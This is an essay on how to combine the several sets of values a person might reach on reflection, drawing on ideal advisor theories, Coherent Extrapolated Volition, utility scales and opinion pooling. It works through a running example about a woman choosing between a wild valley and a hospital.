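# How to combine the values a person might reach on reflection

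## Reflected values and why a person may have several

A person's reflected values are the values they would hold after thinking longer, learning more and correcting mistakes. Philosophers have long used the idea to explain, without appealing to an outside standard, how people can be wrong about their own good. A person may have several sets of reflected values, although philosophers and ordinary speakers tend to talk as if there could be only one. Someone who met the same books and experiences in a different order might settle into different convictions, and each resulting set would have some claim to be what the person valued on reflection. Anyone who wants to act on their reflected values today may therefore have to make a single choice even though those sets conflict.

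A *reflection procedure* is a specified way of idealizing a person, such as giving them all the relevant facts and plenty of time. A *reflected self* is a version of the person, with settled values, that a reflection procedure could produce. The *endpoint distribution* assigns a probability to each reflected self the person might become. The problem is how to derive a single guide to choice from that distribution, and whether averaging over it makes sense at all.

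### Ideal advisors

On the simplest account, what is good for a person is whatever they want. The nineteenth-century philosopher Sidgwick doubted this in *Methods of Ethics* because people can want champagne that is sure to disagree with them, or revenge when their real interest lies in reconciliation. A person may also never regret a choice that was bad for them, because some ways of living change what a person wants. Someone who sinks into "the life of a contented pig" may be content until death. Sidgwick therefore defined a person's good on the whole as what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them.

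In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) tests what a person should want by consulting an idealized version of him, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of the person's constitution, history and circumstances. This idealized self is asked what he would want his ordinary self to want if he were in that self's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. The question has to be about what Lonnie should want, because his idealized self has different needs. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't need more information, but he might well want Lonnie to seek some.

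Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal advisor theories. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) lists the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls among the many who developed or endorsed them. Sobel was replying to David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks desires *make* things good should prefer improved desires to actual ones. Changing the batteries in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to track. If the watch's reading made the time what it is, no reading could be wrong. Sobel answered that information lets people respond to what their options would really be like. Similarly, cleansing the palate between ice creams lets a taster find out which flavor they like, without presuming which it will be. This seems a good defense of adding information, but it helps less with other changes that reflection procedures often include,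 such as removing desires a person would rather not have. Procedures that differ on those changes may well produce different selves.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) brought the idea to artificial intelligence. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The essay starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for a box that he wrongly guesses contains it. His decision is for the empty box, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for the box with the diamond. This extrapolation is short, and Fred would accept it at once. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible futures of the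 same Fred would probably write different AIs.

Yudkowsky gave names to two ways in which a volition can fail to be a single clear thing:

- **Spread** is unpredictability in where the extrapolation leads. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because of physical randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too hard to carry out.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A person who would not want the banana on getting it, and would complain indignantly on not getting it, is muddled about bananas.

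An endpoint distribution records spread. Muddle lies within one person's outlook, and a reflection procedure has to clear it up before the resulting self can count as having settled values. If there is more than one way to clear it up, muddle at the start becomes spread at the end. Yudkowsky noted that extrapolating a person's wish to be better could reduce or increase spread. It might fall if someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia once they were nicer, but rise if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, because that uncertainty carries into many other decisions.

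The essay also gives an early, informal rule for acting under spread. Yudkowsky considered a case where remote future selves have an 80% chance of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecake that exists. Under this rule, uncertain future selves have more power to forbid actions than to require them. The rule does not cover cases where two selves want incompatible things and both have good reasons.

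### Too many voices

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) raises an objection about disagreement known as "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so a fully informed version of a woman at thirty and a fully informed version of her at sixty may give opposite advice. Picking one of these advisors looks arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to favor one age over another. Combining their advice requires some way to weigh one advisor's gains against the other's losses. A defender of full information accounts could insist that full information would bring all the advisors to agree, but that is a substantial claim about human psychology and needs its own argument. Some defenders have replied by proposing that the advisors form a parliament.

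It is hard to avoid these problems by having a single advisor survey and compare every possible life, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress, whereas choosing between peach and licorice ice cream leaves the chooser's tastes unchanged. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be so changeable that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them. Norlin rightly points out that Rosati never proves such an advisor impossible. But the weaker claim that nobody can take in both lives from a neutral position would be enough to cause trouble, because it would leave several advisors, each of whom fully appreciates only one of the lives.

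Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, illustrates the problem with an agent called Greenie, who wants the things most people want, such as health, friendship and interesting work, and also has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, Greenie might become a conservationist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker or a violent eco-terrorist. The eco-terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would be horrified by the eco-terrorist, even though both started with the same desires.

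Horne rejects the suggestion that a person should follow whichever ideal self is closest to the actual one. Closeness could mean keeping the most present values, the strongest, or the longest held, and several selves might tie on any of these measures. A more serious problem is that the reason for consulting ideal selves was that the actual self is often mistaken, so resemblance to the actual self is an odd basis for choosing among them. Horne concludes that every ideal self has an equal claim. Even if that is right, Greenie may be more likely to end up as some ideal selves than as others. An endpoint distribution adds this information, though whether likelihood should count for anything is a separate question.

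How much disagreement to expect among a person's reflected values depends partly on whether the order of reflection affects the result. Railton argued that an advisor's wants are definite because a large change in belief can be built from small ones, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire. He conceded in a footnote that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, and called that a big "if".

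A woman who will one day have a say over the future of a remote valley might come to hold different values depending on the order of her experiences. In one version of her life, she spends a hard winter nursing in a district with no clinic. When she later reads the great defenses of wilderness, they seem to her the work of people who never needed a doctor in a hurry. In another version, she reads the same books first and spends ten summers in the backcountry. When she later goes through the same winter of nursing, it moves her, but she sees the call for a local hospital as one more demand on land that has already lost too much.

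Some experimental evidence suggests that the order in which people consider moral cases affects even professional philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, showed philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in varying order. In one case, a bystander saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, the bystander saves the five by pushing a heavy man into its path. The doctrine of the double effect distinguishes the cases by holding that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect.

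After judging the cases, participants said whether they accepted that principle. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen the switch first endorsed it, against 46% of those who had seen the push first. When the experimenters also ordered a second pair of cases to sway opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Ethics specialists with doctorates were no steadier, at 62% and 29%. All of them had seen every version of the cases by the time they answered, so the groups had received the same information in a different order.

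The order of a few cases in a questionnaire is very different from the order of a life's experiences, and longer reflection might remove the effect. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made participants wait briefly and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario, but the effects on their judgments were no smaller. However, Schwitzgebel describes the results for a related principle, about doing harm and allowing it, as messy. The experiments make it reasonable to take more than one endpoint seriously, but they provide little evidence about how far apart the endpoints of a really long reflection would lie.

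### Utility functions

Combining the views of several reflected selves requires some information about how strongly each self prefers one option to another. A ranking gives only the order of the options. If a self ranks a hospital above a clinic and a clinic above nothing, it might consider the clinic nearly as good as the hospital or barely better than nothing.

The self's preferences over gambles provide the missing information. Suppose we assign the hospital a utility of 1 and no health care a utility of 0. We then offer the self a choice between the clinic for certain and a gamble that yields the hospital with probability *x* and no health care otherwise. The self will gamble if *x* is close to 1 and take the clinic if *x* is close to 0. At some value of *x* in between, it is indifferent, and that value is the clinic's utility. For example, if the self is indifferent at even odds, the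 clinic has a utility of 0.5.

A *utility function* is a complete set of such numbers for one self. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists whenever preferences over gambles meet a few conditions. The self must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in circles. There must be no option so good or so bad that small enough changes in its probability never matter. And if the self prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with some third gamble. The self then always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

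EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number *a* and adding any number *b* gives u′ = a·u + b, which represents the same preferences. With a = 100 and b = 20, the three outcomes above become 20, 70 and 120, and the clinic still matches the even gamble, since half of 120 plus half of 20 is 70. Squaring the original utilities would preserve the ranking but misrepresent preferences between gambles. The clinic would drop to 0.25, which describes a self who would accept a one-in-four chance of the hospital in its place.

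The zero point and unit of a temperature scale are also arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, so it is meaningless to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 10°C to 20°C is half the step from 20°C to 40°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Utilities can't be converted between reflected selves the way temperatures can be converted between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both temperature scales measure the same thing, so anyone can work out the conversion by comparing two thermometers in the same water. But each self's utility function comes from that self's own choices among gambles, and those choices contain no information about how its unit compares with another self's. Converting between two selves' utilities requires a *common scale*, a choice of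 units that makes differences in utility comparable across selves, and that choice has to be based on something other than the two sets of preferences.

### The valley example

The woman with a say over the valley will be the running example. Suppose that reflection would lead her to become one of two selves. Self A, with probability 0.4, cares only whether the valley stays wild. Self B, with probability 0.6, cares only about health care and values partial improvements in it. The table gives each self's utilities for four options, on that self's own scale from 0 to 1.

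| Option | What happens | Self A (probability 0.4) | Self B (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Wild valley, no clinic | 1 | 0 |
| q | Wild valley, modest clinic in town | 1 | 0.5 |
| r | Large hospital in the valley | 0 | 1 |
| s | Small clinic in the valley | 0 | 0.5 |

Utility differences can be compared within a column. For self B, moving from no clinic to a modest clinic is worth exactly as much as moving from a modest clinic to a large hospital. But the two columns are not yet comparable with each other. Between q and r, self A's utility changes by 1 and self B's by 0.5. Doubling every number in self B's column would make the two changes equal without altering any of self B's preferences, so these numbers don't show that self A has twice as much at stake. The 1 at the top of self A's column means only that self A considers nothing on the list better.

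The woman can rule out some options without a common scale. Self A is indifferent between p and q, and self B prefers q, so q is at least as good as p for both selves and better for self B. Likewise, r is at least as good as s for both and better for self B. She therefore has no reason to choose p or s, but both stay in the table because some methods of fixing the units depend on the whole list of options. The remaining choice is between q, which self A prefers, and r, which self B prefers.

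## What the probabilities mean

Self A has a probability of 0.4 and self B a probability of 0.6, but these numbers could describe three quite different situations.

On the *hidden-answer reading*, one set of values is right for the woman and she doesn't know which. The 0.6 is how confident she should be that health care is what really matters. On the *chance reading*, reflection could take her to either self, and both would be legitimate outcomes. The 0.6 is her chance of becoming self B. On the *indeterminacy reading*, no fact settles which reflection procedure counts. One reasonable procedure leads to self A and another to self B, so her reflected values are indeterminate, much as it is indeterminate how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. It is then hard to say what the 0.6 measures.

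The obvious way to use the numbers is to average. This requires a common scale, so let the exchange rate *k* be the number of self B's units that one of self A's units is worth. The average values of the two remaining options, in self B's units, are:

q: 0.4 × k × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4k + 0.3

r: 0.4 × k × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Option q wins if k is above 0.75, and r wins if it is below. The arithmetic is the same on all three readings of the probabilities, but the case for relying on it differs from one reading to another.

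### A hidden answer

If one answer is right, averaging is ordinary reasoning under uncertainty. A doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has will weigh each treatment's results by how likely each infection is, and the woman can do the same with her two candidate sets of values.

In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky holds that uncertainty about values only works as uncertainty if some conceivable observation could resolve it. He describes an agent for whom eating cake has a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a motive to study political history, since that could help it find out the utility of eating cake. Suppose instead that the agent's values depend on how a fair quantum coin landed inside a sealed box that explosives have since destroyed. If the agent thinks it can never learn the result, it will behave from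 then on as if it had a single fixed utility function, which is the plain average of the two candidates because the coin is fair.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes the same point with a formula in *Probabilities, weights, sums*. An agent has to maximize 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are two ways of scoring outcomes. Each 0.5 could be the probability that a scoring is the right one, or a weight for how much that scoring matters. For any action *a*, the expected score on the first interpretation is

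0.5 × E(R₁ | a) + 0.5 × E(R₂ | a) = E(0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ | a)

and the right-hand side is what an agent with fixed weights would maximize. The two agents therefore behave identically unless they can learn something that helps tell R₁ from R₂. If they can, only the agent with probabilities has a reason to go and find out.

This means the hidden-answer reading assumes more than it seems to. Some possible observation would have to be able to show the woman that self A was right. If reflection can lead to either self, watching herself reflect wouldn't show her this, because she would learn only where one path had taken her. Either there must be a moral truth that doesn't depend on her reflection, or all good reflection must lead to the same self, leaving her unsure only which one it is.

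A person can also know that an answer exists without knowing the exchange rate. An online discussion, *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, began with the suggestion that one kind of uncertainty can be turned into the other. Someone who discovers that apples are twice as valuable as they thought could pretend to have received twice as many apples. One commenter replied that twice as many apples are not usually twice as valuable. At least in simple cases, the person can correct for this by changing the number of apples. If utility is the square root of the number of apples, for example, they can pretend to have four times as many.

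Another commenter raised a problem that is harder to solve. Suppose there is an even chance that a human life and a chicken's life have the same value, and an even chance that the human life is worth a million times more. If we set the human life at 1 under both hypotheses, the chicken's life averages slightly over 0.5, so a human is worth about two chickens. If we set the chicken's life at 1 instead, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, but the answers differ by a factor of 250,000. A third participant proposed asking how much money one would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. The reply pointed out that this only holds fixed the value of a dollar instead of the value of a chicken.

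In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, Armstrong (2017) tried a more formal way of converting a kind of uncertainty that nobody knows how to handle into a familiar kind. A commenter suspected that he was "getting something for nothing", and guessed that the hidden assumption was in how the argument paired up two sets when other pairings were possible. The suspicion seems right in general. A woman who is unsure which self is right also has to judge how much would be at stake if each were right, and the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 don't measure that.

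### Several legitimate results

Armstrong also describes a case in which nothing remains to be discovered. Someone has never thought about population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. We run a hundred reasonable simulations in which this person learns about the subject, varying the presentation a little each time. In 45 runs they endorse total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. In 15 they endorse average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by well-being per person, and in 40 a compromise.

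By assumption, we now know everything about the opinions this person might reach. Armstrong calls what is left *fuzziness*. It resembles uncertainty, because the numbers 45, 15 and 40 can go into a formula as probabilities would, but further knowledge can't reduce it, so somebody has to decide how to resolve it. Armstrong's options include rounding to the most common view, weighting the views by frequency, weighting them equally, and using a "smooth minimum", which favors outcomes that no view rates very badly. He considers them all valid as long as nobody has set a rule for such cases.

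These options give different answers for the valley. The table assumes that k is 0.6 and uses a plain minimum instead of a smooth one. Unlike averaging, the minimum also requires the zero points of the two scales to match.

| Rule, with k = 0.6 | Score of q | Score of r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier self, B | 0.5 | 1 | r |
| Weight by frequency, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.6 | r |
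| Weight equally | 0.55 | 0.5 | q |
| Take the lower of the two selves' scores | 0.5 | 0 | q |

Someone who favors the average therefore needs a reason for it other than accuracy. One possible reason is that if both selves have a legitimate claim, a compromise that gives each some influence over the valley may seem fair. But compromises are usually between parties who both exist and both have to live with the result, and the woman will become at most one of these selves. It makes more sense to treat the compromise as one between tendencies she has now, such as her love of wild places and her sympathy for the sick. The weights should then presumably depend on how strong those tendencies are, which isn't the same as how often each would win.

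Concern for the person the woman may become gives probability a clearer role. If she will actually spend years thinking about the valley, 0.6 is a forecast of the values she will hold when she has to live with her decision. Giving weight to those values now is a bit like saving for one's own old age. But this reason covers only reflection that will actually happen, and many reflection procedures involve more time and information than anyone will ever have.

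A person can predict that her values will change without having any reason to defer to the change. For example, she might predict a 60% chance that a hospital company's advertising will manipulate her into wanting a hospital. She has to judge which changes would be legitimate before she gives their probabilities any weight.

### Counting paths

It may seem natural that a value should weigh more if more paths of reflection lead to it. On the hidden-answer reading, this is because each path provides evidence. Suppose that both selves are equally likely to be right at the outset, and that each path independently finds the right answer with probability 0.6. If 60 paths out of 100 lead to self B, the odds that self B is right are

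(0.6 / 0.4)⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1

The woman should then be nearly certain of self B, although only 60% of the paths lead there. Real paths would be far from independent, because they all start from the same woman with the same blind spots, so they would provide much weaker evidence. Still, the share of paths that lead to a self would equal the confidence they justify in it only by coincidence.

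On the chance reading, paths aren't evidence of anything. A defender of weighting by frequency could say that a value the woman would reach by almost any path depends more on her character, and less on accident, than one she would reach only by an unusual path. This seems reasonable when one value turns up in 999 paths out of 1,000, but less persuasive when the split is 60 to 40. A value can also turn up often for bad reasons. For example, weighting by frequency would give all the weight to an idea the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines, which is so gripping that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information but is still, in some sense, wrong.

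Frequencies also depend on what counts as a separate path. Suppose the woman becomes self B if her first formative experience is nursing, and self A otherwise. We treat every order of experiences as equally likely and count how many lead to self B:

- With two experiences, the winter of nursing and an education in wilderness, nursing comes first in one order out of two.
- If we split the education into the books and the summers in the backcountry, nursing comes first in two orders out of six, or a third.
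- If we also split the winter into three months, a month of nursing comes first in 72 orders out of 120, which gives the 0.6 of the valley example.
- If we then count each of the ten summers separately, the share falls to 3 in 14, or about 0.21.

At k = 0.6, the average favors r if self B's share is 0.6 and q if it is 0.21, even though nothing about the woman has changed from one line to the next.

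Real chances don't have this problem. If a health service assigns its trainees to remote districts by lottery, the lottery sets the woman's probability of nursing first, however we divide up her winter. Such chances help us forecast her actual life, but a hypothetical reflection procedure has no lottery unless someone writes one into it, so its probabilities partly reflect the choices of whoever specified it.

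### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith's main doubts concern that choice. He questions the view that things are valuable for a person *because* an idealized version of the person would value them. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programming has a slot containing the goal of making paperclips. Engineers could give this robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing what is in the slot. They wouldn't need to ask what an ideal version of the robot would want, because they could read the slot.

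People's desires, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, with no separate part that holds their values. Idealization is supposed to turn all of this into settled values. On this view, a person's true values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can choose a procedure by checking that it preserves them.

Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a procedure anyway. One is to ask what a person would value with full information, which seems like a good standard for everyone, whatever their attitudes. The result may depend on the order in which the person learns things, though, and even complete knowledge wouldn't tell them how to settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. A being with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who begs him to create something Carlsmith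 can't understand instead of a world of happy puppies. He sees no obvious way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

He finds the same difficulty in a more ordinary case. An altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. They regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but would regard it as an insight after reading it. The altruist's values therefore depend on whether the procedure includes the book.

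New facts can also split a value in two. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. The everyday idea of heat has led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the science of how warmth feels. Someone who values "heat" in their food, and then learns that chili and hot soup produce it in different ways, could go on to value either kind, both or neither, and the discovery doesn't determine which.

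A different approach is to let the person's present attitudes determine the procedure. This seems to fit the idea that their values should be their own, but Carlsmith raises three objections. A person may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. It is also unclear why preferences about procedures should have authority over all the person's other preferences. And the approach implies that a person can't be wrong about procedures, even though some people would happily pick one that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned anything.

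Letting the *idealized* self choose the procedure would allow for such mistakes, but it is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. We could require only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that the self it produces approves of it, but far too many procedures would pass. A brainwasher who turns someone into a devotee of paperclips can probably also make them grateful for the brainwashing. The valley example has a milder version of this problem, because each self approves of the order of experiences that produced her. Self A would say that ten summers outdoors taught her what the land was worth before anyone asked her to give it up. Self B would say that nursing showed her what people need before fine writing could distract her.

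Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a person's values are whatever ten copies of them would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, since wherever the process stops, it could have made a mistake that a longer one would catch.

He expects that none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagree about a great deal else, so doing those things would still be a mistake. Similarly, people can be unsure which voting system is best and still unanimously reject one under which everyone loses horribly. Beyond this partial consensus, he thinks a person has to create their values by choosing, and should treat idealized selves as advisors whom they are free to ignore, even if the selves all agree.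 Someone who learned that every reasonable procedure would turn them into a villain could still refuse to go along with it.

His argument is strong against the assumption that there is a single right procedure to discover, but it gives less reason to think that reasonable procedures would disagree about any particular choice.

### Whether reflection converges

If all reasonable procedures led to the same values, nobody would need to choose among the procedures, and the endpoint distribution would assign a probability of 1 to a single self. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen. Railton's account required it to be at least roughly true, since he assumed that the order of changes makes no difference in the end.

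*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether different people's values would converge. It rejects several reasons for optimism. One is that some apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Another is that some disagreements come from errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Very capable AI could correct both kinds of mistake. It could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points.

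However, Forethought argues that people seem close together today partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be near each other after ten meters, but far apart after a hundred miles. People also agree about goods such as health because health is useful for almost any purpose, and they may stop agreeing once they can pursue their ultimate aims directly. The online post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* similarly argues that a Marxist and a libertarian might treat their neighbors in much the same way, but each would probably hate the universe the other would design.

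The walking analogy assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back. Suppose a person's view on some question is a position on a line, and each round of reflection moves it by a random step with a typical size of 1. After 100 rounds the typical distance from the start is √100, or 10, and after 10,000 rounds it is 100. But if each round also moves the position a tenth of the way back toward some central view, the typical distance from that view levels off at about 2.3. So how far apart people end up depends a lot on whether good arguments pull them in a common direction.

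Forethought doubts that the pressures toward convergence are strong enough, because ethics has many "free parameters", or details that argument and evidence don't fix. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, could still disagree about which experiences are best. Procedures for reflection have free parameters too, such as how much weight they give to intuition against simplicity and how far they let a person drift from their starting views. A single person reflecting several times has only one starting point, which removes one source of divergence, but the procedure could still vary.

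However, Forethought is asking whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, which it takes to be a very small target. The woman needs much less agreement. If all her reflected selves preferred q to r, their disagreement about which experiences are best wouldn't affect her decision.

Philosophers have also studied convergence with formal models of *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting one's principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found in computer simulations that the method increases agreement but doesn't produce a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a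 small number of them. The two findings are compatible, since views can move closer together without merging. Simplified agents can't show how far apart a real person's endpoints would be, but the models undermine the idea that making one's views coherent is enough for convergence.

Reflection might also never settle. A person who keeps returning to old arguments could move among several outlooks indefinitely. There would then be no endpoints to assign probabilities to, so the probabilities would have to represent something else, such as the share of time the person spends in each outlook.

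A person might act as if reflection converges, because if it does, they benefit from following it, and if it doesn't, no answer was right and they lose nothing. This is a good argument for someone with few convictions. But if the woman already loves the valley as it is, she could lose a place she cares about by following a conclusion she would have rejected had she read the same books in a different order.

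### What every self accepts

Yudkowsky has said that his proposal for AI never assumed that extrapolating a person's volition would give a coherent result. The word "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts that cohere. He wrote that where there are multiple attractors (stable outlooks the extrapolation might settle into), the AI "should hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself." A satisficing avenue is a course of action that leads somewhere good enough, even if it isn't the best. His original essay has similar advice. If humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should not guess, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

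Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, gives the example of people who coherently want an AI not to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If people's volitions seemed not to cohere on anything, the most likely explanation would be that someone had defined extrapolation badly.

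This advice suits a powerful machine that can leave most decisions to others, but it is less useful to a person who has to make the decision herself. The woman has no programmer to call, and while she keeps her options open, sick people in the district go without a clinic. Option q might appeal to someone who wants to preserve future choices, since a hospital can be built later and a wilderness is hard to restore, but its appeal depends on the value of waiting.

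The *unanimity rule* is a more exact version of acting only on what coheres. It ranks one option above another if every reflected self considers it at least as good and at least one considers it better. The person then discards any option that ranks below another available one. This fits the indeterminacy reading well, because the person relies only on judgments that hold whichever procedure counts. Similarly, we can call a man definitely bald if he counts as bald on every reasonable way of drawing the line.

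In the valley example, the rule discards p and s, which the woman could already do, but it can't choose between q and r, because the two selves disagree about them. These results don't depend on the exchange rate or the probabilities, so they would be the same even if self A's probability were 0.01. Averaging also discards p and s whenever k and both probabilities are above zero. For example, q's average exceeds p's by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, whatever k is. A person who doesn't know which of the three readings is correct can therefore discard p and s with some confidence.

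*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems* (2019) considers two ways to represent uncertain objectives in AI systems. One is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The other is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Applying the unanimity rule to an endpoint distribution produces a partial order and discards the probabilities. Getting a complete ranking from the same distribution requires further assumptions, such as those of the theorem that supports weighted sums.

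The gap is not always filled by adding a rule that the woman should change nothing unless every self accepts the change. If the valley is now wild and has no clinic, the rule allows her to move from p to q but not from p to r, so q wins. But if the valley already has a small clinic, both selves accept a move from s to either q or r, and the rule does not tell her which to choose. The rule also gives special weight to the way things happen to be, and the woman's reflected selves have given her no reason to do that.

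Any single self can also block the rule's verdicts. Suppose one more reflection procedure would produce a self C, who loves solitude and prefers p to q because even a modest clinic in town would bring more visitors. The rule then no longer excludes p, however unlikely self C is. The woman could exclude selves whose probability falls below some threshold, but this brings back the problem of counting paths. She could instead exclude selves that come from bad procedures, but then she has to say which procedures are bad.

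## Estimating and pooling the probabilities

To estimate probabilities like the 0.4 and 0.6 in the valley example, the woman would need to specify a reflection procedure, work out where it leads under many different circumstances, and count the results. If she can't settle on a single procedure, she will have several sets of probabilities to combine.

### Building the distribution

Suppose the woman has a helper who can simulate her reflection. The work would go roughly like this:

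1. They choose a procedure, including which influences to keep out.
2. They vary the starting point and the order of learning. She might begin from her views at thirty or at forty, and come to the nursing, the books and the backcountry in any order. They also have to decide how often each variation should occur.
3. They run the procedure many times and record her final preferences each time, including her preferences between gambles.
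4. They group runs with similar results. Each group becomes one reflected self, and its share of the runs becomes that self's probability.

Without such a helper, she has to imagine the runs. She could think through a dozen possible life histories, talk to people who started out like her and lived differently, or look at how her own past experiences changed her mind. None of these gives her a random sample, because dramatic histories come to mind more easily than dull ones.

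Even perfect simulations would leave some error, because a limited number of runs rarely matches the underlying probabilities exactly. If each run leads to self A with probability *p*, and the *n* runs are independent, the standard error of self A's share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a probability of 0.4 and 100 runs, this is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049

Two standard errors either way give a range from about 0.3 to 0.5 for self A's probability, P(A), which is wide enough to affect the decision. Averaging favors q if k is above 0.5 × P(B)/P(A). That threshold is about 1.2 if P(A) is 0.3, and 0.5 if P(A) is 0.5.

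With 10,000 runs, the standard error would fall to 0.005, assuming the runs are independent. If 100 runs consisted of ten life histories with ten small variations each, and the variations never changed the outcome, they would provide only as much information as ten runs, and the standard error would be 0.155. More runs also can't show whether the procedure was a good one.

### Grouping similar results

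No two runs are likely to end in exactly the same utility function, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore. Suppose the woman ends up caring only about wilderness in 40 of 100 runs and only about health care in the other 60. In half of the health-care runs she values a modest clinic at 0.3, and in the other half at 0.7, on a scale where the hospital is worth 1. We could treat all 60 runs as self B, who values the clinic at 0.5, or we could count two selves with a probability of 0.3 each.

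If the woman follows her likeliest self, her choice depends on whether she has one health-care self or two. With one, she chooses r. With two, self A becomes the likeliest at 0.4, and she chooses q. Averaging is safer here because, as long as the runs share a common scale, the clinic contributes the same amount in both cases, 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.3 with two selves and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with one.

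She could group runs by the option they favor, which would put all the health-care runs together, since they all favor r. But the groups would depend on which options are on the list. If the hospital had only an even chance of getting built, the runs that value a clinic at 0.3 would still gamble on the hospital, while those that value a clinic at 0.7 would take the clinic. Grouping by the distance between utility functions requires a cutoff, and grouping by reasons requires a view about which reasons count as different. Each method is reasonable for some purposes, so I see no neutral way to group the runs.

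### Combining two procedures

Suppose two procedures seem equally reasonable. In the *discussion procedure*, the woman reads widely and argues with other people. In the *solitary procedure*, she studies alone for decades. Either can lead to self A, self B or self C, who loves solitude. The discussion procedure gives the three selves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the solitary procedure gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

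Most of the mathematics for combining such distributions comes from work on panels of experts, where it is called opinion pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, also mention a single person whose different "selves" disagree about how safe mountaineering is. The same formulas can be used for reflection procedures, but the arguments for a particular formula may not apply, because a reflection procedure isn't an expert and its distribution isn't an opinion.

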